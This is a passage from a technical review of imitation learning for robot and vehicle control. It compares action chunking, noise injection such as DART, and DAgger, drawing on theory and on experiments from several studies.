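The density matters because it ensures that there is data in every direction. If the learner has a small average error over a neighbourhood of states, smoothness implies that its response to small deviations is also close to the expert's, so it inherits the expert's stability. In the two-machine example, all the states lie on the line p = 0 and have no density in the plane, so the theorem does not apply.

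A weaker condition is enough for linear machines. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (Xia, Li and Mou, 2026) proves that a small enough training error makes the learner stable if the expert's states, taken over the whole run and over random starts, vary in every direction.

A skilled expert tends to make both conditions harder to meet, because it quickly brings different starting states onto the same path. Random disturbances can spread the states out again, and Simchowitz and colleagues name Gaussian noise in the actions as one natural source of such data.

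### Executing actions in blocks

On an open-loop stable machine, the learner can avoid exponential error without new data by using action chunking, in which the policy observes the state, predicts the next ℓ actions and executes them all before observing again. In the two-machine example, the instability came from the learner reacting to p at every step. During a chunk the learner does not react, so the machine's own stability shrinks the error.

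Zhang and colleagues calculate how long a chunk has to be. If two runs are a distance D apart when a chunk begins, they are at most

(1 + L) C² ℓ ρ^(ℓ−1) D

apart when it ends. With L = C = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the factor in front of D drops below 1 when the chunk has 17 steps or more, and from then on errors shrink from chunk to chunk. The calculation assumes that each predicted chunk is what a stabilizing policy would do on some stable machine, which need not resemble the real one. The total error in execution is then at most a constant times the training error, whatever the length of the task. Predicting a chunk and executing only its first action does not bring this benefit. On an open-loop unstable machine long chunks are dangerous, and chunking badly damaged performance on a simulated running "half-cheetah".

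Chunking is common in robotics, but stability explains only part of its success. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, trained policies on 90 simulated manipulation tasks with human demonstrations. Policies that chose one action at a time from an observation several steps old did as well as chunking or better. Chunking did reduce compounding error, but people also react with a delay, so an old observation predicted their actions better than a current one. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Policies that observed the state at every step almost completely failed where chunks of 24 actions worked, but adding a random delay to the step-by-step policy closed much of the gap.

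An engineer can test the stability assumption before relying on it. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) replays a recorded sequence of actions, adding an error to the first action about as large as the trained policy's typical error, and measures how the gap between the runs with and without the error changes over time.

### Disturbing the expert by a fixed amount

An open-loop unstable machine needs different data. The procedure that Zhang and colleagues analyse is a simpler relative of DART that never looks at the learner:

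1. Record a share α of the runs with the expert acting normally.
2. In the other runs, compute the expert's action at each step, add σz to it, and execute the sum. Here z is a random vector with a length of at most 1, and σ sets the size of the disturbance.
3. Label each state with the expert's action for that state, without the disturbance.
4. Train the learner once, by ordinary supervised learning, on all the runs together.

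To see where the disturbances take the machine, let δ_t be the gap at time t between a disturbed run and the undisturbed run from the same start. For small disturbances, a linear approximation gives

δ_{t+1} ≈ (A_t + B_t K_t) δ_t + σ B_t z_t

The matrices A_t and B_t describe how the next state responds to small changes in the state and the action, and K_t describes how the expert's action responds to the state. All three are measured along the undisturbed run. The gap at time t is the sum of all earlier disturbances, each carried forward by the machine and the expert together. If each component of z has variance 1, the covariance of the gap is σ²W_t, where

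W_t = Σ_{s=1}^{t−1} Φ_s B_s B_sᵀ Φ_sᵀ

and Φ_s is the product of the matrices A + BK from step s + 1 to step t − 1. W_t is the controllability Gramian. Its large eigenvalues belong to the directions in which small pushes on the actions move the machine farthest.

Like the noise, the learner's mistakes slightly perturb the actions, so they enter through the same B_t and propagate through the same matrices. The noise therefore produces the most data in the directions where the learner's errors build up most.

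Suppose a machine has two state variables, each with its own action, and the expert shrinks a deviation in the first by only 5% per step and a deviation in the second by 90%. A learner with a constant error of 0.01 in both actions eventually drifts by 0.2 in the first variable and by 0.011 in the second. Noise in the actions with a standard deviation of 0.1 eventually spreads the first variable by about 0.32 and the second by about 0.10. The spread is thus about three times as large in the first variable, where the learner needs more correction. Neither the noise nor the learner's mistakes would move a third variable that no action could influence.

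This is why the procedure doesn't require persistent excitation in every direction. Zhang and colleagues prove that the learner only has to match the expert's response in directions where the Gramian's eigenvalues exceed a threshold. In a nonlinear machine, errors also spread into other directions, but only by an amount on the order of the squared error. For a smooth policy and small errors, this is too small to cause runaway growth.

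### The guarantee for noise injection

The main theorem for noise injection compares two sums of squares. The trajectory error adds up the squared distances between the learner's and the expert's states and actions when each runs alone from the same start, and counts at most 1 per step. The training error adds up the squared differences between the learner's actions and the labels over an equal mixture of disturbed and undisturbed runs. Zhang and colleagues prove that

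trajectory error ≤ constant × T σ⁻² × training error

under these assumptions:

- The machine is stable under the expert, in the exponential incremental sense.
- The dynamics, the expert's policy and the learner's policy are all smooth, so their slopes change at a limited rate.
- The learner's and the expert's actions change at a limited rate with the state.
- σ is below a limit that depends on the smoothness and the stability.

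The machine may be open-loop unstable, in which case training on expert runs alone can lead to error of order 2^T. For a fixed training error, doubling σ within the permitted range divides the bound by four. In practice, a larger σ may also raise the training error, because the learner must fit a wider range of states.

If the learner's errors do not have rare extreme values, the factors T and σ⁻² affect only a term in the squared training error. With enough data, this term becomes negligible and the bound no longer depends on the length of the task. An engineer would then need enough disturbed runs, but would gain little from recording more.

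The theorem supports the mechanism more strongly than it supports any particular noise level. In a detailed version of the bound, the largest permitted σ is proportional to (1 − ρ)¹³. If ρ = 0.9 and the other constants are close to 1, this limit is about 10⁻¹³, whereas the experiments used σ values such as 0.5 and 1.

Earlier work reached similar conclusions with stronger requirements. Zhang and colleagues trace the stability-based approach to two papers from 2022. In one, Tu, Robey and colleagues studied how the degree of incremental stability affects how much data imitation needs. In the other, Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues trained the learner to match the expert's derivatives as well as its actions. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) summarizes their result as showing that this keeps the learner's error small on its own runs if the expert is incrementally stable.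 Their method requires information about how the expert's action changes with the state, which a human demonstrator cannot supply. Noise injection obtains this information indirectly, from the labels at neighbouring states.

### Why some runs should stay undisturbed

Training data made up only of disturbed runs may never include the states that matter most. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this on a system with x' = x + u and an expert that applies u = −x. Starting at distance 1 from the origin, the undisturbed expert reaches it in one step and stays there. Under noise, each later state is the latest disturbance, σz.

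If the machine has many state variables and actions, a random vector almost never has a length near zero. The disturbed states then form a shell around the origin, and the data contain nothing from inside it, where the undisturbed expert spends nearly all its time. A learner can fit every label perfectly and still be wrong at the origin. If the slope of its error can change at a rate of up to C_π, the error there can reach the order of C_π σ², because smoothness limits how far it can depart from the expert within a distance σ. The squared trajectory error is then at least of order

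C_π² σ⁴

however many disturbed runs the learner has, as long as none of them enters the gap. A single undisturbed run would expose the mistake.

The probability of such a gap is at least 1 − n exp(−√d), leaving out constants, where n is the number of runs and d is the number of actions. For 100 runs, this bound is above zero only if the machine has at least 22 actions. A quadrotor with four motors would probably produce some disturbed states near the expert's path by chance, so the drift may matter less for a quadrotor.

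The lower bound also explains why earlier analyses recommended very little noise. For data without undisturbed runs, Zhang and colleagues derive an upper bound that sums two terms, one proportional to the training error divided by σ² and the other proportional to σ². The best σ therefore shrinks as the learner fits its data better. Adding undisturbed runs removes the second term, so the engineer can use as much noise as the smoothness conditions allow.

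### Whether the disturbances must follow the learner

On an open-loop unstable system, a learner that does not know the dynamics needs demonstrations of the expert acting away from its usual path, unless the expert's own runs are already well spread. The theory does not require the expert to adapt to the learner, because demonstrations recorded before training with disturbances of fixed size are enough to reduce error growth from exponential to linear. PLATO's visits to imperfect states may therefore matter more than its attempt to match the learner's states.

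Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that MPC does not strictly satisfy the theorem's smoothness assumption. Its actions can change abruptly, for example when a motor reaches its maximum speed. The theorem also guarantees little for a learner with a large training error, such as a half-trained or very small network, because the learner may leave the neighbourhood that the noise has covered. A teacher that follows the learner could have an advantage in that case.

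The theorem also assumes that the expert's action depends only on the current state. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tested the procedure with a scripted expert that violates this assumption. Noise injection improved performance in some settings, but it did not clearly reduce the need to execute actions in long blocks. The test could not isolate the effect of noise on compounding error because the noise also made the expert's intentions harder to infer.

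Xia and colleagues give a case where training on the learner's own states provably beats plain supervised learning. Their expert stabilizes a simulated plasma by cancelling the plasma's own electric field. The expert's runs all contain a single wave pattern. They construct a learner that copies the expert except for a constant error of size ε in a second pattern, which never appears in those runs. The plasma amplifies this error by about 29% per unit of time, so making ε ten times smaller delays the loss of control by only about nine units. If the learner's error is instead small in the states it reaches itself, instability grows at most polynomially.

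That lower bound is weaker than the one from the two machines, because it concerns a policy constructed to fail and does not show that training would produce such a policy. The comparison is also with undisturbed expert runs, so it leaves open whether fixed noise that excites the second pattern would have been enough.

Some researchers still fit the noise to the learner. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) estimates the disturbance from the differences between the learner's predictions and the expert's recorded actions, then generates extra training examples around the expert's corrections. A person therefore does not have to demonstrate repeatedly under noise. Zhang and colleagues leave for future work the question of how much this adaptation helps when the data already include fixed disturbances.

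## Experiments that separate state coverage from the number of labels

A round of DAgger adds labels and also covers new states, so either change could explain an improvement. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to hold a quantity fixed, such as the number of labels, runs or training updates, or the computing time.

### Object retrieval with equal numbers of labels

*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) held the number of labels and training updates fixed. In its task, eleven objects lie close together in a square workspace 45 centimetres wide. A robot arm pushes them, choosing from 16 short movements, until a gripper could reach a chosen object from above. The arm often blocks the camera, so the learner often sees only some of the objects. The learner also receives a prediction of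 how the pushes should go, which a simulator computes once before the run.

The researchers trained the teacher network by reinforcement learning and gave it the location of every object. It succeeds in 96.7% of the test scenes, though it isn't strictly optimal. Each label gives the teacher's probabilities for all 16 movements.

The researchers first trained a learner on the teacher's own runs. They then ran three rounds of DAgger in which the learner chose every movement. As controls, they trained one learner on many more teacher runs, and another only on states the learner had visited, with no more labels than the original learner had.

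| Training data | Labels | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's runs | 26,373 | 66.7% |
| Teacher's runs | 111,555 | 78.8% |
| Learner's runs only | 26,373 | 87.8% |
| Teacher's runs and one DAgger round | 57,125 | 87.1% |
| Teacher's runs and two DAgger rounds | 84,429 | 89.0% |
| Teacher's runs and three DAgger rounds | 111,555 | 90.7% |

Every learner received 10,000 training updates. Each figure averages three training runs on the same 511 simulated scenes.

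With 26,373 labels, labeling the learner's states instead of the teacher's raised success by 21.1 percentage points (95% interval 18.3 to 23.9). Collecting four times as many labels in the teacher's states raised it by only 12.1 points. With 111,555 labels each, DAgger led by 11.9 points (9.5 to 14.4), although about a quarter of its labels came from the teacher's runs.

Most of DAgger's gain came in the first round, which added 20.4 points. The next two added 2.0 and 1.7, and both intervals include zero.

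The 26,373 labels are only those in the final training set. In the study's algorithm, the first learner trains on the teacher's runs before it visits any states, so the total number of labels computed was probably higher. The learner with one DAgger round allows a stricter comparison, because its 57,125 labels include those from the teacher's runs. It still beat the learner trained on 111,555 labels from the teacher's runs by more than 8 points.

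The two methods also failed in different ways. The learner trained on 26,373 labels from the teacher's runs ran out of allowed movement in 18.0% of scenes and pushed an object out of the workspace in 15.3%. After three DAgger rounds, these rates were 2.1% and 7.2%. The first rate fell more, which suggests that the plain supervised learner often got stuck in arrangements from which it had never seen the teacher continue.

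The comparison shows that labels from the learner's runs were more useful, but it does not fully explain why. Training on those runs changes both the positions of the objects and the learner's other inputs, which include its previous movement and a memory of earlier observations. In the teacher's runs, the previous movement was always the teacher's, so a learner trained on them may have come to rely on it, much as the network in *Aero-VPA* learned to repeat its last command.

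Boyalakuntla and colleagues also ran trials on a physical arm, but without the plain supervised learner, so the evidence on coverage comes entirely from simulation.

### Large gains without a matched control

Other recent studies report larger first-round gains but did not hold the number of labels fixed. In *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, Fan and Obst (2026) trained small networks to defend a goal in simulated air hockey by copying a larger network. In a pilot with one architecture and one random seed, a network trained with plain supervised learning saved 67.1% of shots when the puck stayed visible. After one DAgger-style round, a network with the same architecture saved 98.7%.

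That round also added 20,000 runs to the original 20,000. The main training recipe limits passes through the data rather than updates, so a larger data set can also mean more updates. All the networks in the main study received the extra round, so there is none without it to compare them with. Still, a shortage of labels seems unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the original runs already contained 713,257 labels.

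Fan and Obst also measured the shift directly in a separate run. For each learner-generated history, they calculated the distance to the nearest history in the training data. At the 95th percentile, this distance was 16.8 times as large as for histories from new teacher runs.

*S2M-Trek* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a wheel-legged robot that carries loose balls. With five balls, the learner kept them all on board in 4% of tests after plain supervised learning, 72% after one DAgger round and 85% after seven. On a stricter measure of success, the rates were 0%, 14% and 17%. The paper attributes the plateau to what the learner can represent, not to a lack of data. Again, no learner was trained on an equal number of extra expert labels for comparison.

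A DAgger round can also fail to improve accuracy. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) describes two tasks in which a network places markers on recordings of animals. Plain supervised learning completed neither task correctly. The researchers then collected 50 runs per task in which the network chose 90% of the actions, and repeated these examples until they made up about a quarter of the training data. Accuracy stayed at 0%, and in all 60 tests the network reached the 500-step limit without placing a marker.

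The paper concludes that the tasks were too difficult and that distribution shift was not the cause. The experiment supports this only weakly, because a network that rarely gets past the start of a task produces runs with few labels for the later steps. This is a reason to let the expert act more often at first, as Ross and colleagues did with their schedule for β.

### Fitting the noise to the learner's errors

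In the retrieval study, the learner had to act in order to reach useful states. DART, the noise-injection method of Laskey and colleagues, leaves the supervisor in charge and tries to imitate the learner's errors statistically. It works in rounds:

1. The supervisor performs the task while the program adds Gaussian noise with covariance Σ to its actions. The program records the undisturbed actions as labels.
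2. The program trains a learner on all the data so far.
3. On runs held out from training, it compares the learner's action u_θ with the supervisor's action u* at every step, and averages the products of the errors:

   Σ̂ = average of (u_θ − u*)(u_θ − u*)ᵀ

4. It rescales this matrix to obtain the noise for the next round:

   Σ = α Σ̂ / (T tr(Σ̂))

The trace tr(Σ̂) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ̂. It equals the learner's average squared error per step, summed over all the motors. α is the engineer's guess at the final learner's total squared error over a run of T steps.

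Step 3 sets the shape of the noise using Σ̂, the covariance that makes the learner's actions most probable under a Gaussian centred on the supervisor's action. If the learner's typical error is 0.2 in one motor and 0.1 in another, and the two errors are unrelated, the diagonal entries of Σ̂ are 0.04 and 0.01. The program then disturbs the first motor twice as strongly as the second.

Step 4 sets the size of the noise. The learner will probably make larger errors alone than it does on the supervisor's runs, because it will meet less familiar states. If the engineer expects the squared error to triple, α is 3T × 0.05, and the standard deviations of the noise rise to about 0.35 and 0.17.

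DART follows the learner less closely than PLATO's teacher does. If a learner steers 0.2 too far to the left in every state, DART adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, which pushes left and right equally often, while PLATO's teacher would lean only to the left. DART also uses the same noise distribution in every state, however reliable the learner is there.

### DART's results in simulation

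Laskey and colleagues tested DART on four simulated bodies that have to move forward without falling: Walker, Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Humanoid. Hopper has 3 controls and Humanoid has 17. The supervisor was a network trained by reinforcement learning, and the learner had the same architecture, so it could in principle represent the supervisor exactly.

Keeping only 50 state-action pairs from each demonstration made the tasks harder and kept the number of labels equal across methods. After 20 demonstrations, each learner on the three smaller bodies had about 1,000 labels. On Humanoid, the tests continued to 200 demonstrations, or about 10,000 labels.

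DART's learners performed as well as DAgger's on all four bodies, while plain supervised learning did worse on Walker and Humanoid. With DART and DAgger, each learner's error on its own runs converged with its error on the supervisor's runs. This gap closed more slowly with plain supervised learning.

The methods differed much more in the reward earned during data collection. On Humanoid, DART's noise reduced the supervisor's reward by only 5%, while the policies that DAgger executed earned over 80% less than the supervisor, even though the supervisor chose half of the actions on average. On a physical robot, a drop that large could mean repeated damage.

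DART also needed a third of DAgger's computing time on Humanoid, mostly because DAgger retrained its learner after every demonstration. A second version of DAgger, with the same number of labels and the same retraining schedule as DART, did worse than DART on Walker and Humanoid. DART can retrain rarely because an outdated learner affects only the size and shape of the noise, whereas in DAgger it keeps choosing actions.

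The researchers did not examine step 4's rescaling in these tests. In simulation they set α to T tr(Σ̂), which leaves the fitted covariance unchanged. They used larger values of α only in a grasping trial with human supervisors.

### Fixed noise against DAgger and DART

DART's results leave open whether the noise has to adapt to the learner. The theory of Zhang and colleagues implies that it does not, and they tested this on newer versions of Half-Cheetah and Humanoid, using the noise-injection procedure from their analysis. Half of the runs were undisturbed, and the disturbances in the other half had a fixed length.

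They gave each method the same number of runs, each up to 300 steps long. DAgger and DART split these runs into five equal rounds. After each round, DAgger updated the learner and DART updated the noise. For every setting, the researchers trained five networks and tested them on 100 runs.

On Half-Cheetah, sufficiently large fixed noise clearly improved on plain supervised learning and did about as well as DAgger and DART. On Humanoid, fixed noise was more reliable than either. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to poor runs by DAgger's early learners and to DART concentrating its noise too strongly in some directions.

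The Humanoid comparison held the number of runs fixed but probably not the number of labels. A run ends when the figure falls over, so a DAgger learner that falls early collects fewer labels per run than a stable expert. The researchers limited the fixed noise so that the expert still completed about 80% of the possible steps. Some of the advantage of fixed noise may therefore come from more labels. Half-Cheetah does not have this problem, and the methods performed about equally there.

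In a further test on Half-Cheetah, they varied the share of undisturbed runs from 0% to 100%. Mixing disturbed and undisturbed runs helped when there were few runs in total. Once there were enough disturbed runs, the exact share made little difference, as their theory predicts.

### Why isotropic noise failed in one study and worked in the other

Laskey and colleagues also tested noise that was equally strong in every direction and did not adapt to the learner. It performed badly and produced unsafe policies, so they concluded that the noise has to be optimized. However, Zhang and colleagues successfully used fixed noise that also favours no direction.

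The most obvious difference is the size of the disturbance, and a convenient measure of this is its average squared length. For Gaussian noise, this equals the trace of the covariance matrix.

| Noise | Half-Cheetah (6 controls) | Humanoid (17 controls) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions, Laskey and colleagues | 6 | 17 | Poor |
| Random covariance, Laskey and colleagues | 0.005 | 0.005 | Poor |
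| Random covariance, Laskey and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.5 | As good as DART |
| Random covariance, Laskey and colleagues | 5 | 10 | Poor |
| Fixed length, Zhang and colleagues | 0.0001 to 1 | 0.0025 to 0.0625 | Good at the larger sizes on Half-Cheetah, reliable on Humanoid |

The noise that failed in the DART study had a standard deviation of 1 in every control. Half-Cheetah's controls range from −1 to 1, so about a third of the time the noise in a given control was larger than the expert's strongest possible command. If the two studies used the same units, the squared length of this noise was at least 6 times that of any noise in the later tests on Half-Cheetah, and at least 270 times on Humanoid.

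The experiments with random covariance matrices support this explanation. Laskey and colleagues drew the shape of the noise at random, independently of the learner, and varied only its size. Noise with a squared length of 0.5 matched DART's performance. Fitting the noise to the learner's errors was thus a good way to find the right size, but the shape of the noise seems to have mattered little in these tests.

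The right noise size also depends on the task and the expert. A squared length of 0.005 was too small in the DART study, but values from 0.0025 to 0.0625 were enough for the later Humanoid expert. An engineer who doesn't fit the noise to the learner must therefore try several sizes, which uses up some of the labels saved by collecting the data only once.

The share of undisturbed runs is a less likely explanation. In the DART study, only the first demonstration for the isotropic method was undisturbed, while half of the runs in the later study were. But in the later study, this share made little difference when there was enough data, at least on Half-Cheetah.

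The number of labels may have mattered more. Learners in the DART study had 1,000 labels after 20 demonstrations, while 20 full runs in the later study contained 6,000. Large disturbances spread the states widely, so 1,000 labels may have been too few to cover them. No published experiment appears to vary noise size, the share of undisturbed runs and the number of labels on the same task, so their separate effects remain uncertain.

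### The same states with worse labels

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the undisturbed labels matter by disturbing every run on Half-Cheetah and varying only whether the recorded labels included the disturbance. The learners improved when the labels left it out, but the results were catastrophic when the labels included it. A disturbance of length 1 shifts each control by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the labels that included it were often far from what the expert intended.

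Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, made a similar comparison with smaller disturbances. In one task, a hand-written program steers a point around an obstacle to a target. They either disturbed the motion of the point itself, which left the recorded actions correct, or added noise to the program's actions and recorded the noisy actions. They matched the sizes of the disturbances and the noise so that both methods produced the same distribution of states.

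In the mildest test conditions, learners trained on 10 demonstrations succeeded in 97% of tests when the labels were correct and 86% when they were noisy, averaged over four sizes of disturbance. With 1,000 demonstrations, the averages rose to 99% and 91%. As in the one-variable calculation, zero-mean errors partly cancel when there are many labels near each state, but the gap between correct and noisy labels did not close completely.

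They also examined demonstrations by people who steered a simulated arm to place a square nut on a peg. A learner succeeded in 36% of tests when trained on 100 demonstrations by the better operators, and in 2% when trained on 100 by the worst operators, whose demonstrations took almost twice as long. The worst operators' data covered the states more widely by the researchers' measure, but this did not make up for the clumsy actions recorded as labels.

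### Coverage that is too wide

Too much variety in the demonstrations can hurt a learner even when every label is correct. Belkhale and colleagues trained learners on 200 demonstrations of the nut task, which a hand-written program produced while the arm's motion was disturbed by different amounts. They then tested the learners under mild and stronger disturbances.

| Disturbance in the training data | Success under mild disturbance (0.05) | Success under stronger disturbance (0.2) |
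|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 57% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 47% | 54% |
| 0.4 | 31% | 48% |

Success rose and then fell in both columns. The number of demonstrations was fixed, so larger disturbances spread them over more states and left fewer near each state.

Belkhale and colleagues describe this thinning with a formula. Suppose the program records N examples of what follows a given state, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ disturbs each of the d state variables. The learner then acts perfectly from the same state, under the same noise. The probability that its next state lies within a distance ε of at least one recorded example, in every variable, is

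P = 1 − (1 − erf(ε/2σ)^d)^N

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. With four state variables and 50 examples, P is 98% when σ equals ε, but only 25% when σ is twice as large. Collecting 200 examples raises the second figure to 69%. The more state variables there are, the faster coverage thins out, because one unfamiliar variable is enough to make a state new.

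The formula underestimates learners that can generalize, and it treats every direction alike. It also leaves out the benefit of noise to a learner that makes mistakes. Belkhale and colleagues describe that benefit with a second model, in which noise widens the region enclosed by the recorded examples, so more of the learner's errors fall inside it. Together, the two models predict that an intermediate amount of noise works best, as in the table.

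Other studies have found that moderate variety in the demonstrated paths works best. *Geometric Entropy* (2026) measures how much the shapes of the paths in a data set vary. Its experiments on physical robots used 100 demonstrations at each of five levels of variety and 40 test runs per setting. As variety increased, success often rose and then fell. The learner could not recover from an unusual start when the paths were nearly identical, while too much variety meant that similar situations were paired with conflicting actions. The best level of variety was lower for larger data sets, which already covered many starting positions.

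*DiscoDemo* (2026) generates demonstrations by reinforcement learning, with an adjustable reward for finding different solutions. Demonstrations became more varied as this reward increased, but the learners that copied them were most successful at an intermediate setting. Above that setting, the demonstrations became less reliable.

Demonstrators who choose different routes also increase state coverage, but they make the labelling policy inconsistent. An adaptive teacher or an expert disturbed by injected noise should largely avoid this problem, because a single policy supplies the actions across the varied states. Either method can still leave too few labels in each region of the state space.

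Training on a mix of the expert's states and the learner's can also work better than training on either alone. *VIRGO* (2026) trained a camera-based policy for a simulated humanoid and varied the share of simulated environments in which the expert acted alone. Of the five settings tested, 30% worked best for both handling objects and sitting down, clearly ahead of 0% and 100%. The 0% setting also removed the expert's occasional actions in the other environments, so the difference between 0% and 30% may not come only from the change in share.

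The expert's states gave no such benefit in the retrieval study, where a learner trained only on labels from states the learner visited did as well as one that also had all the original expert labels. Runs by the expert alone may matter more in tasks where a poor learner rarely reaches the later stages.

### When the learner's states are harder to learn from

A learner's mistakes may lead to states that require complicated recoveries, which a good controller never needs. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) examines when the difficulty of learning these recoveries outweighs the benefit of better state coverage. It compares human-centric sampling, where a supervisor performs the task, with robot-centric sampling, where the learner acts and the supervisor supplies labels afterwards, as in DAgger.

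Their first experiment used 100 random grids in which a simulated robot had to reach a goal and avoid penalty squares. With equal amounts of data, a simple linear learner did better with robot-centric sampling but never matched the supervisor. A learner based on deep decision trees matched the supervisor equally fast with either method, even when the researchers replaced the correct label with a random one 30% of the time.

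The result fits the view that a learner with enough capacity and data suffers little distribution shift. Both conditions matter. In DART's tests, plain supervised learning still fell behind on two bodies when it had only 50 labels per demonstration, although the learners had the same architecture as the supervisor. In the retrieval study, the learner had far more data but could not see everything the teacher saw, and a gap of 11.9 points remained.

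Their second experiment shows that robot-centric sampling can hurt performance. A simulated point starts at (−15, −10) and has to reach the origin. In a region beyond the goal, the point behaves as if it were four times as heavy, so the best controller there follows a different linear rule, but the learner can represent only one. The supervisor never enters the heavy region, and a learner that copies its runs converges to the supervisor's performance. Under DAgger, early learners overshoot into the heavy region, so later ones have to compromise between the two rules, and none reaches the supervisor's performance.

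DAgger raised the training loss by more than it reduced the shift. The extra states it collected were also irrelevant to a learner that had mastered the task. An adaptive teacher could cause the same problem by following a poor learner far enough, but it would probably override a learner that overshot badly.

Laskey and colleagues also prove that more data does not always correct such a failure. In their example, a robot makes three decisions, and the learner can represent only two policies, "always left" and "always right". The supervisor goes left at the first decision. The robot usually ends up on a branch where left is also correct for the other two decisions, but with probability 1/4 it slips onto a branch where right is correct for both. "Always left" therefore makes 0.5 mistakes per run on average, and "always right" makes 1.

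Suppose the single initial demonstration contains a slip. Its labels are left, right, right, so the learner chooses "always right". Every run by this learner then enters the right-hand branch and receives the same three labels, so the majority stays the same however many rounds follow. The learner gets stuck this way with a probability of 25% after one initial demonstration and 1.6% after five. More runs by the supervisor would eventually correct it, because each run contains on average 2.5 left labels and 0.5 right labels.

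The example does not contradict DAgger's guarantee, because "always right" is the best available policy on the states that this learner visits.

### Labels that people give afterwards

In the 2016 study, ten people also trained a physical robot arm to push one object away from a group. Each person first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more (human-centric sampling) and separately labelled 40 of the learner's runs by watching a video at half speed and marking the correct movement with a mouse (robot-centric sampling). With 60 demonstrations in each data set, the learners succeeded in about 60% of tests after human-centric sampling and 40% after robot-centric sampling.

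The number of demonstrations was equal, but the states and the quality of the labels both changed. Laskey and colleagues found signs of problems with both. The learner's runs included positions that required it to back up or change direction quickly, and its predictions on held-out data were less accurate. When five of the participants tried to reproduce their own controller movements with the mouse, the correlation between the original and reproduced movements was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending the arm.

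The inconsistent labels are mainly a problem for human teachers, because a planner or a trained network can label states without feeling how the robot responds. The result therefore favors noise injection when a person demonstrates, since that person stays in control, but it is weak evidence against DAgger with an automatic expert.

### What each comparison held fixed

The table lists the main comparisons. All of them used simulation except the trial with ten people.

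| Study | Fixed quantity | Executed policy | Result | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyalakuntla and colleagues, object retrieval | Labels and training updates | Teacher or learner | 66.7% against 87.8% with 26,373 labels | The value of the learner's states |
| Fan and Obst, air hockey | Architecture and random seed | Teacher, then learner | 67.1% before the extra round, 98.7% after it | Nothing on its own, because labels and states both changed |
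| Laskey and colleagues, DART | Demonstrations and labels per demonstration | Expert, mixture with learner, or expert with fitted noise | DART equal to DAgger on four bodies | Whether noise can replace the learner's own actions |
| Zhang and colleagues, fixed noise | Number of runs | Expert with fixed noise, DAgger or DART | About equal on Half-Cheetah, fixed noise more reliable on Humanoid | Whether noise must follow the learner, though label counts probably differed on Humanoid |
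| Zhang and colleagues, recorded actions | Runs and size of noise | Expert with fixed noise | Undisturbed labels helped, noisy labels were catastrophic | Label quality |
| Belkhale and colleagues, point and obstacle | Demonstrations and distribution of states | Hand-written program under disturbance | 97% with correct labels, 86% with noisy ones, from 10 demonstrations | Label quality |
| Belkhale and colleagues, nut and peg | Demonstrations | Hand-written program under growing disturbance | Success rose, then fell | The amount of coverage |
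| Laskey and colleagues, random grids | Amount of data | Supervisor or learner | The learner's states helped a linear learner but not deep decision trees | The role of the learner's capacity |
| Laskey and colleagues, ten people | Demonstrations | Person or learner | About 60% against 40% | Nothing on its own, because states and label quality both changed |

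## Trials on physical vehicles and robots

Engineers encountered distribution shift on a real vehicle about two decades before the first bounds on it appeared. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network) dates from the late 1980s. Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning* as a network with a single hidden layer that learned steering angles from camera and laser measurements. Laskey and colleagues recount that its developer, Dean Pomerleau, observed it drifting towards the edge of the road. The network had few examples of recovery to copy because it was trained on good driving.

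Software can create examples of recoveries from recordings of good driving. It can shift an image recorded from the middle of the lane sideways, so that the car seems to be half a metre too far to the right, and pair the altered image with a steering command that leads back to the middle. Tagliabue and How, in *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC*, count ALVINN among the methods that generate extra training pairs from recorded ones. Such pairs are an early form of the idea behind the adaptive teacher, since they combine imperfect states with corrective labels. However, the car never visits those states, so the data are only as good as the rules that alter the image and the steering command.

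### People who teach under disturbance

In DART's physical trial, a Toyota HSR, a household robot with an arm, had to use camera images to reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard, pushing other boxes and bottles aside. Four people with experience in robotics, but not in imitation learning, taught it in three ways.

Each person first gave 10 ordinary demonstrations, from which the program estimated the learner's errors. The person then gave 30 more without noise, 30 with noise set to three times the estimated squared error, and 30 with noise set to six times that error, in an order that varied between people. Each network trained on the first 10 demonstrations and one set of 30. A test counted as a success if the robot recognized the bottle and had a clear path to it. The judge did not know which network was running.

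The networks succeeded in 49% of tests after plain supervised learning, 79% after moderate noise and 72% after stronger noise. These figures are consistent with 20 tests of each person's network, or 80 per method. If so, moderate noise led to 24 more successes than plain supervised learning, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. The two noise levels differ by only five or six successes, which is weak evidence that the stronger noise was worse.

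Laskey and colleagues suggest that the stronger noise may have been too much for the people. Their analysis assumes that noise doesn't change the supervisor's choices. A planner meets this assumption, but a person reacts with a delay. If noise pushes the arm two centimetres to the left, the person may continue for a fifth of a second with a command that suited the old position, and the program stores that command as the label for the new one. The person may also over-correct, or hold back because they expect another push. Stronger noise widens the coverage but is likely to make all these errors larger.

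The trial therefore changed the states and probably also the quality of the labels. But the labels are more likely to have become worse than better, so the gain more likely came from the wider range of states. Laskey and colleagues did not test DAgger or unfitted noise on the robot, so the trial doesn't show whether the noise had to match the learner's errors.

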